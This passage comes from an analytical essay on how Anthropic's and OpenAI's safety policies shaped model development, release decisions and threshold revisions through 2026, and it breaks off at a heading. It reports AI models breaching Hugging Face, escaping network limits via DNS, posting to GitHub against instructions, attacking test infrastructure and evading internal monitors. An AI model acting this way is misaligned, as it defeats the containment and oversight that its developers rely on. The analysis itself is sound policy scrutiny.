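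Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic also said evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company. But unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own examiner, METR, which experts told Reuters was a concern. METR's reputation gives it a good reason to be honest, but a company that disliked its findings could look for a friendlier reviewer next time.

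Most of these reviews also begin with the company's own argument, so a reviewer may spend weeks checking eight pathways and never think of a ninth. METR raised both problems when it reviewed the 2025 pilot, warning that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review and saying that outsiders should also make their own assessments, possibly with different threat models.

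METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside those companies would run without authorisation. METR could choose which danger to examine and apply the same approach to all four companies, although each company had to agree to take part.

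## What the policies have changed in development and release

Outside reviewers can check a company's evidence about its models, but nobody can observe what the company would have done without a policy. It may add a safeguard because its policy requires one, because an incident has embarrassed it, because officials and customers are worried, or because its staff think the safeguard is a good idea. Several of these reasons often apply at once.

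Timing gives some evidence of whether a policy changed what a company did. The policy probably had some influence if the company did what it prescribes soon after deciding that a model may have reached a threshold, but probably less if the company was already doing the same thing or also does it for dangers that the policy leaves out. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which want to appear to keep their promises. Their accounts are more convincing when the companies admit to drawbacks or mistakes, or give reasons for their actions that are unrelated to the policy.

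| Case | What the company did | Did its policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards | Yes |
| Biology at OpenAI, summer 2025 | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as its models approached High | Yes, before release |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI delayed the release for more safety checks | OpenAI named no threshold |
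| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations | No |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model, July 2026 | OpenAI paused internal use | OpenAI named no threshold |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI paused some work and limited access to hacking abilities | Yes, but an incident had already slowed OpenAI down |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI stopped training and testing them for 11 days | No, an incident prompted it |
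| Automated research, November 2026 | Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold | The RSP requires security work and reports, but no pause |

### Anthropic's classifiers

RSP 2.2 required Anthropic to switch on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have built equally good safeguards without the policy.

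Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritised them largely because of pressure from the RSP. He thinks that without this pressure, only some people would have prioritised work on jailbreaks, and the defences would have been weak because strong ones require so many things to go right.

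Karnofsky is unsure whether protecting against novices with biological weapons deserved so much of the company's energy, although he expects the experience to help against other kinds of misuse. His doubts make his account more believable, because he claims only that the policy changed what people did, not that the change was worth the effort. But he helped invent these policies, so he has some interest in finding that they work.

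Anthropic also found that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost. The case is therefore good evidence that a policy can get a company to do difficult work, but weak evidence about what a company will do when a policy requires a large sacrifice.

The policy also had a smaller but possibly longer-lasting effect on how staff discuss changes to the classifiers. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have discussed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers work, people have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Staff can still make the change if someone is willing to defend it in writing.

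### Anthropic's security work

The RSP also changed Anthropic's security, though the benefits are less obvious. Much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. These limits work because a model's weights take up a lot of space. For example, if the weights filled two terabytes and a thief could send out only 10 megabits a second (both invented numbers), copying them would take about 18 days, which would give security staff a good chance of noticing.

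Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet and is glad that Anthropic expanded its capacity for security work. But he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He is no longer sure that protecting the weights should have come first, and he accepts some blame for emphasising it. The policy changed what Anthropic did, but the same effort spent differently might have made the company more secure.

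The RSP's requirements for ASL-4 had much less visible effect. Karnofsky also doubts that the old RSP ever made people sacrifice everything else to its safety goals, and he would not have wanted it to. He attributes most of its influence to ordinary company pressures, because missing a public goal would embarrass Anthropic, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews.

### OpenAI's High ratings

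OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar rule for models rated High in biology. When OpenAI published the current version in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen its safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites this as an example of the framework guiding the company. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools, and treated it as its first High model in biology.

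The timing suggests that the framework had some influence, because OpenAI started preparing before any of its models had reached the threshold. But this account is the company's own short summary, written 14 months later, and it lacks Karnofsky's detail about how the policy changed people's priorities. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards the month before, and it says that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. OpenAI may have been following its own framework, Anthropic's example or both. If Anthropic's example mattered, the RSP deserves some of the credit for OpenAI's safeguards.

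In February 2026, OpenAI released its first model rated High for hacking, and it says it has strengthened its protections with every launch since. It trains its models to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to catch what the models miss, and searches past activity for abuse. None of these protections covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI has also delayed a release without naming any threshold. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report, in July 2025 the company indefinitely postponed an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, to carry out more safety checks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI's framework may have played some part, since it requires tests before a release, but Altman's reason would apply equally to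 a company with no policy. Safety may not have been the only reason, since Aidan Clark, a vice-president, said the team needed more time to perfect the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

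Anthropic's RSP 3.1 was in force at the time. The later version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its list of changes since 3.1 does not mention removing one, so hacking ability alone could not have obliged Anthropic to restrict the model. The weapons thresholds would not explain the decision either. For known weapons, Anthropic's plan calls for the ASL-3 protections, which the company already used on models it sold to the general public.

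Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The RSP may still have helped indirectly. By April 2026 Anthropic had been running classifiers on its public models for about a year, and it had staff who were used to deciding which customers should be exempt. A company without that experience might have found it harder to offer a dangerous model to only some people. But the decision to restrict Mythos Preview seems to have come from Anthropic's own judgement of the danger, which suggests that a company's leaders can be cautious even when no threshold requires it.

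### Astra and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 are harder to classify because the company had two reasons to slow down. Its models had breached Hugging Face in July, and on the night of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

A model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

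On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported that the framework required this, and that it could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking.

But earlier that week, members of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI had paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart.

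The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. In its September 1 update, it linked the two-week pause specifically to the breach, as Fortune (2026) had when reporting on the announcement. The breach would probably have led to the pause even without the framework.

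The threshold had a clearer effect on monitoring. After the breach, OpenAI required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models used tools. On August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, citing the possible Critical rating.

These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, and says the new security standards caused high costs and delays in its research. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The expense suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than look responsible, but it does not show how much the framework contributed,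 because the breach had also given the company good reason to spend the money.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. By August 18, some training and tests met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run did not resume until August 28.

This is consistent with a generous reading of the framework. OpenAI had to halt development only until it had specified a Critical standard, so it could write the new requirements and let each job resume once the job met them. It was also more cautious than a strict reading demanded, because it acted before concluding that Astra was Critical. However, the 2025 framework did not set out what a Critical standard would involve. OpenAI had to work that out while a valuable model was on hold, so it was setting the conditions for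 resuming work that it wanted to resume.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. During one test, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it had built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after first warning that the model might be Critical.

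At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and defenders were to get wider access later. OpenAI also monitored the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers used it with tools, which it had not done so broadly before.

The evidence for these safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59), though they would then have to get past the classifiers as well.

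OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving very hard hacking problems, as had happened at Hugging Face. Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI therefore released Astra, its first Critical model, after finding that monitoring was less dependable for it than for Sol.

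In a rough comparison of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, a written threshold for hacking did not obviously lead to a longer delay before release. Anthropic had no such threshold and waited about two months before it released a safer version of Mythos to the public. OpenAI had one and released Astra after four weeks. This does not prove that OpenAI was less careful, because the models were different and OpenAI had already spent months improving its cyber safeguards.

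### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. OpenAI's network restrictions had not fully blocked the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses, and the agent used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report.

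Procedures OpenAI had announced a month earlier required staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. If the alert that day counted as serious, staff responded far too slowly. OpenAI also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way, and its system had underrated the severity of some of them.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November statement. OpenAI later built a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the system helps only after someone gives that order, OpenAI also revised its procedures for intervening.

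OpenAI kept looking for weaknesses when it resumed training on October 1. Its tests found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how it had set up its research systems, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*.

A containment failure caused this pause, and the accounts of it mention no threshold. By then Astra had reached Critical, and OpenAI had decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. The framework may have contributed to the decision to pause, because it requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, but a company with no framework would also have had a strong reason to stop.

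### Whether a policy has ever stopped a training run

The delay to OpenAI's largest run in August is the best candidate for a case of a policy changing development. The framework called for a halt, and OpenAI held the run back while it set higher standards, citing Astra's possible rating. But the breach alone might have caused the delay, and the run went ahead after those standards were in place.

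OpenAI has abandoned models after incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that the company deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face breach, and Mediafax reported that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September 20 incident. Both decisions followed bad behaviour, which can occur without a model reaching any threshold.

The same is true of the long-running internal model whose use OpenAI paused in July. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that the model once posted to public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions were to use only Slack. After rebuilding its monitoring, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour,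 and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

In November, OpenAI said it was slowing its releases and had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These standards cover a model's behaviour as well as its abilities, so they can delay a model that has crossed no threshold. They may come to matter more than the High and Critical ratings.

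GovAI notes that Anthropic's old RSP contained a commitment to pause, but Karnofsky describes no occasion when the company had to honour it. OpenAI's August delays are weak evidence against his view that no leading company would slow down alone because of its policy, since OpenAI did slow down at considerable cost while its competitors carried on. But the delays lasted weeks, and a slowdown of several months would be much stronger evidence.

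### Anthropic's filing

In early November 2026, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The update warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Mowshowitz reported. The warning concerned future models. Anthropic's ongoing assessment had so far found that none of its existing models crossed the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

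Anthropic told investors that AI might speed up its research so much that it could not develop and test the necessary safety measures in time. It admitted that it had not always recognised such acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. This matters because the RSP's requirements depend on Anthropic noticing that it has met the definition.

Under RSP 2.2, the same announcement would probably have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. RSP 3.4 has no such automatic requirement, but Anthropic must continue the security, monitoring and alignment projects listed beside the threshold and report on their progress. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

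The RSP requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe. Neither seems likely at the moment, because OpenAI and Google are close behind or level with Anthropic, and it would be very hard to get strong evidence about the safety of every competitor's unreleased models. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

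AI developers have a strong commercial reason to continue development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the original October filing to mean that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

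Anthropic has since gone somewhat further. It told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changing the RSP to keep humans in control of the process. At the end of November, WPXI reported that Anthropic had delayed training its latest model over safety concerns. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait before using a new model for research.

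In his November essay, Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development, but he wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely, with legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. He presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following the law he proposes. Meeting the threshold may well have made these steps feel more urgent, but the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish its influence from that of the summer's incidents or Amodei's campaign for legislation.

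Anthropic must publish its next Risk Report by about February 2027. If that report needs a full external review, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. It can stop the reviewer from disclosing confidential information, but not from criticising the company.

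## How companies have revised the policies as thresholds came near

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change to the RSP at any time, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Five of the eight revisions so far changed something that Anthropic would soon have had to apply.

| Version | What Anthropic changed | What was close at the time |
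|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead | It switched on ASL-3 less than two months later |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | It switched on ASL-3 eight days later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment and the entry-level researcher threshold | Two weeks earlier, it had said that this threshold was getting hard to rule out |
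| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new weapons | It then had to judge Claude Mythos 5 against the new wording |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Rewrote the AI research threshold | Its next Risk Report covered models as they stood a week later |

Similarly, when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, its recent models had already scored "medium" in that category, the highest score at which the old rules allowed a release.

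The timing of these revisions is suspicious, but it does not prove that a company changed a threshold to avoid crossing it. People read a rule most closely just before it applies, so they are also most likely to find its mistakes then. The timing matters less than what each change let the company do.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required ASL-3 security to protect the model weights from most of the company's employees. The requirement excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", and counted as sophisticated anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

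Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft mattered less than jailbreaks and sabotage by the models themselves.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had called the revision minor, but nobody outside could tell how many employees had this kind of access, and Greenblatt thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also disputed the reasoning:

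- Criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. If the defences need not stop that employee, they may not stop the criminals either, and the standard still covered criminals.
- ASL-3 security had to be good enough until a model reached the next threshold. By then, a stolen model might greatly speed up the AI research of a less careful company or a hostile state.
- Employees can judge security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers them, they have a harder time showing that the company has fallen short of it.

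The point about criminals is the hardest to answer because it does not depend on Anthropic's motives. The company cannot easily claim strong protection against organised crime while excluding one of the most common ways criminals gain access.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had briefly broken its RSP, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, it had little reason to lower that standard a week before the launch. He also listed possible innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or that a late security review had found a gap, which the company covered until the policy changed.

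Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great, and he credited Anthropic with publishing its revisions with the changes marked. He considered most other companies' policies worse. But he complained that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for whether it had complied.

### Was Anthropic meeting the standard?

Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of Anthropic, later argued on the same forum that the company was probably not meeting even the revised standard. In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". But Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have their own AI ambitions. A team of spies could get almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights if a senior executive at one of these companies approved it.

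Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He had long thought Anthropic's security commitments were unrealistically ambitious, but he believed a company that makes such promises should keep them.

An Anthropic employee replied that the RSP did not cover the scenario. Citing a US government definition of insider threats, the employee argued that people at a cloud company with authorised access to the machines were insiders, and that version 2.2 had excluded insiders of that sort. The employee also said that, at this level of capability, Anthropic was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups.

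Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and they had all taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's staff or, at most, its contractors. They thought this would exclude about 50 to 100 people. He estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. The employee conceded that the reading might be idiosyncratic and promised to argue for a clearer policy, but concluded that making the RSP so detailed had been unwise.

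The two sides largely agreed about how the weights were protected but disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. An outside auditor with full access to the data centres would also have been unsure what the promise meant. If two careful readers can disagree by a factor of at least 20 about how many people a security rule excludes, the company can fail the rule under one reading while sincerely believing that it has complied under the other.

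Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the argument without resolving it, by removing the list of attackers that the ASL-3 protections had to stop. Anthropic still promised to maintain or improve those protections. Its recommendation to the industry for known weapons mentions only "opportunistic theft". The new version is probably a more honest account of what the security was for, but it gives critics much less to check.

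### The end of the pause commitment

In its first RSP, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.1 repeated the promise for security: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard." In version 3.0, Anthropic gave recommendations for keeping risk low but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

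Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change, two of which TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) describes in some detail. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a strict federal law looked unlikely. Third, higher levels needed some safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as security against the most capable states.

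The ambiguity is a weak reason for dropping the promise. The old RSP handled it by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold, and the May 2025 decision showed that this could work. Ambiguity does make a long pause harder to justify to everyone else, so a company that stopped work on uncertain evidence could not expect the government to make its competitors stop too.

The argument about impossible safeguards is better, because a company that promises to meet a standard nobody can reach will eventually have to stop or break its promise. But the argument applies only to the higher thresholds, and the new policy also loosened the consequences of missing easier standards. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes regardless of what competitors do.

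Anthropic's main argument in the policy is about competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had caused these problems. Karnofsky wished the change had come much sooner because staff needed to know which safety work to prioritise.

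Anthropic openly dropped the promise and added Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. GovAI prefers this to keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it and using an escape clause when the time came. Using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, whether or not that was true. But GovAI thinks Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is the problem, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism by proposing legislation.

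Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he was worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He does not claim that the company should have kept them in all circumstances, and he thanks it for announcing the change before having to act on it. But he thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons must still accept the loss of trust. He also recalls that many people had earlier believed Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and were disappointed when it did.

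Habryka's evidence is more direct. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He says employees also told him at various events that they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. Outsiders cannot check these private conversations. But Habryka agreed with Anthropic that the old RSP was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, so his account is more credible than if he had been using it to argue that the company should have kept the policy.

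A public exchange supports him. When someone complained that the first RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Among other conditions, he cited Anthropic's promise to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling after that level, but Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1.

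After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the RSP stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. This is a fair reading of his words, and the RSP had always allowed revisions. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would really stop, and that depended on whether the company would change the conditions first. Hubinger also said his case for these policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considered very unlikely.

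aysja argued that people expected a "living document" to change in its details, for example as Anthropic learned more about safeguards. They did not expect it to lose the if-then commitments, which many considered the whole point. Karnofsky answered that large projects often change beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details would change. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Even Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself had been consistent and had never presented the RSP as a promise to pause alone.

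Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks version 3.0 is better than its predecessors. But he also says that much of the first RSP, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He says this "merits criticism" and includes himself among those who acted poorly.

Thomas adds that early discussion of something like the new approach was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions of the policy that still opened with the old public commitment. Discussing the change did not commit the company to it, and the board approved version 3.0 only shortly before its release. But for more than a year, employees knew much better than the public how uncertain the commitment was, while some people outside the company were basing career decisions on it.

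On the evidence, the charge is mostly fair. The text never ruled out a change, but Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had, and benefited from that belief. Hubinger had thought the commitments had a substantial chance of one day forcing a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which was trading at about 0% by April 2026.

Anthropic may still pause voluntarily. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Scripps News reported that at the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This could become the kind of pause Mowshowitz described, but its cost can't be judged after only a few days.

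### Clauses about competitors

The companies have always allowed for the possibility that competitors would be less careful, but the conditions have become looser.

| Policy | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first RSP | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic's second RSP | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
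| RSP 3.0 and later | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors can show that their models are safe | Anthropic must delay as needed; otherwise it decides for itself |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, within limits |

Under Anthropic's second RSP, a competitor had to have reached the threshold first, or be about to reach it. Mowshowitz notes that under version 3.0 Anthropic can reach it first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described the change more narrowly, reporting that Anthropic would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Version 3.0 contains no such condition. A competitor's behaviour matters mainly when Anthropic wants to justify a high risk by comparison, or when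 one of the commitments in Appendix A applies.

Those commitments leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has two competitors with equally capable models, and only one can make a strong case that its model is safe. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, because it has no lead and not all its competitors are safe. One careless competitor is enough to remove the obligation. If every company adopted the same appendix, a company in a closely matched group would have to delay only if all the others had already shown that they were safe and it had not.

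Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a way of signalling intentions and considers both its benefits and its drawbacks small. But he thinks it could become useful if several companies adopted something similar, because a company with good evidence of safety would want to publish it, and the others would then have to match it.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover. It described this as a clarification, and a company can always stop whether or not its own policy says so.

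OpenAI's clause works more like Anthropic's second RSP. OpenAI may lower its fixed requirement only after a competitor has released a dangerous system and OpenAI has confirmed that the risks have changed. Its promise to stay more protective than the competitor means little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. Its promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk is a more serious restriction, but OpenAI judges its own compliance, and the promise gets easier to keep as other dangerous systems appear.

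### The new-weapons threshold

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern".

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as an example | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist |
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for the specialist, from design to use |
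| Size of the harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new definition sets a higher bar for the model's help and a lower one for the resulting harm. A model that helps an expert team test and produce a weapon much faster, but cannot help with the design, might well have met the old definition if the weapon was terrible enough, but would not meet the new one. A model that lets a team with no leading specialist make something as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the new definition but not the old one, which required harm far beyond that of COVID-19.

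The new wording is clearer because testers can at least ask what a specialist does and whether the model could do it. It also lets a company conclude more easily that a model falls short of the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, though nobody has shown that the old wording would have led to a different conclusion.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has had more trouble with the AI research threshold. Version 2.1 had two such thresholds. The lower one was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold in February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic had repeated that it was hard to rule out. The company also stopped promising to write a case about misalignment for any model that reached that threshold, although its Risk Reports include some of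 the same material.

Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, which a model met if it could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant the rate of AI progress. In July, version 3.4 ruled out cases where the overall pace of progress does not rise.

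Compared with version 3.0, the current definition is stricter in some ways and looser in others:

- Anthropic must now compare progress with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, as well as with the rate it would expect. Suppose the effective scale of models grew 9× a year on average from 2018 to 2024, but 12× a year in the fastest period. Doubling the average pace takes 81× in a year, while doubling the fastest takes 144×.
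- The conditions about automation and further acceleration are new.
- Anthropic may now count expected progress, so it can meet the definition earlier.
- The ability to replace the research staff is now enough on its own.

The July exclusion probably did not decide the result, although its timing looks convenient. It took effect a week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models and found them just below the threshold. But it covers cases where progress has not sped up, and METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. The choice of baseline could have mattered more, because the estimate was so close to 2.

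Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its repeated revisions to the definition support this. Anthropic's rules on outside review and on competitors both depend on that definition, which is a poor basis for automatic requirements because the company keeps having to correct it.

If Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to avoid ever meeting it, the attempt failed within months. The company admitted in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold by November 10, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report. Trading in the shares was due to begin nine days later. The day before trading, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI that can build itself, condemned Anthropic in a statement for racing towards it. A company would not lightly admit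 to meeting the threshold in the month its shares were due to begin trading, though by then meeting it no longer required a pause.

### Smaller revisions

Version 3.0 also dropped some risks from the policy. In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised to keep assessing AI's ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and said it would consider restricting access to models with that ability or releasing them in phases. GovAI found no mention of this in version 3.0, and no explanation of why Anthropic had removed it or why it had removed nuclear and radiological weapons.

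Two months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The company had weakened its policy just before the danger arose, but it still did almost exactly what the deleted passage had suggested.

Other revisions strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust order outside reviews and approve the reviewers, when before it had only a right to be consulted about them. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it no longer requires that all staff with ordinary clearance see the complete report, only that at least 200 employees do. Anthropic attributes this change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Employees are supposed to object if the public version leaves out too much, so having fewer readers weakens that check somewhat.

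### What the law fixes

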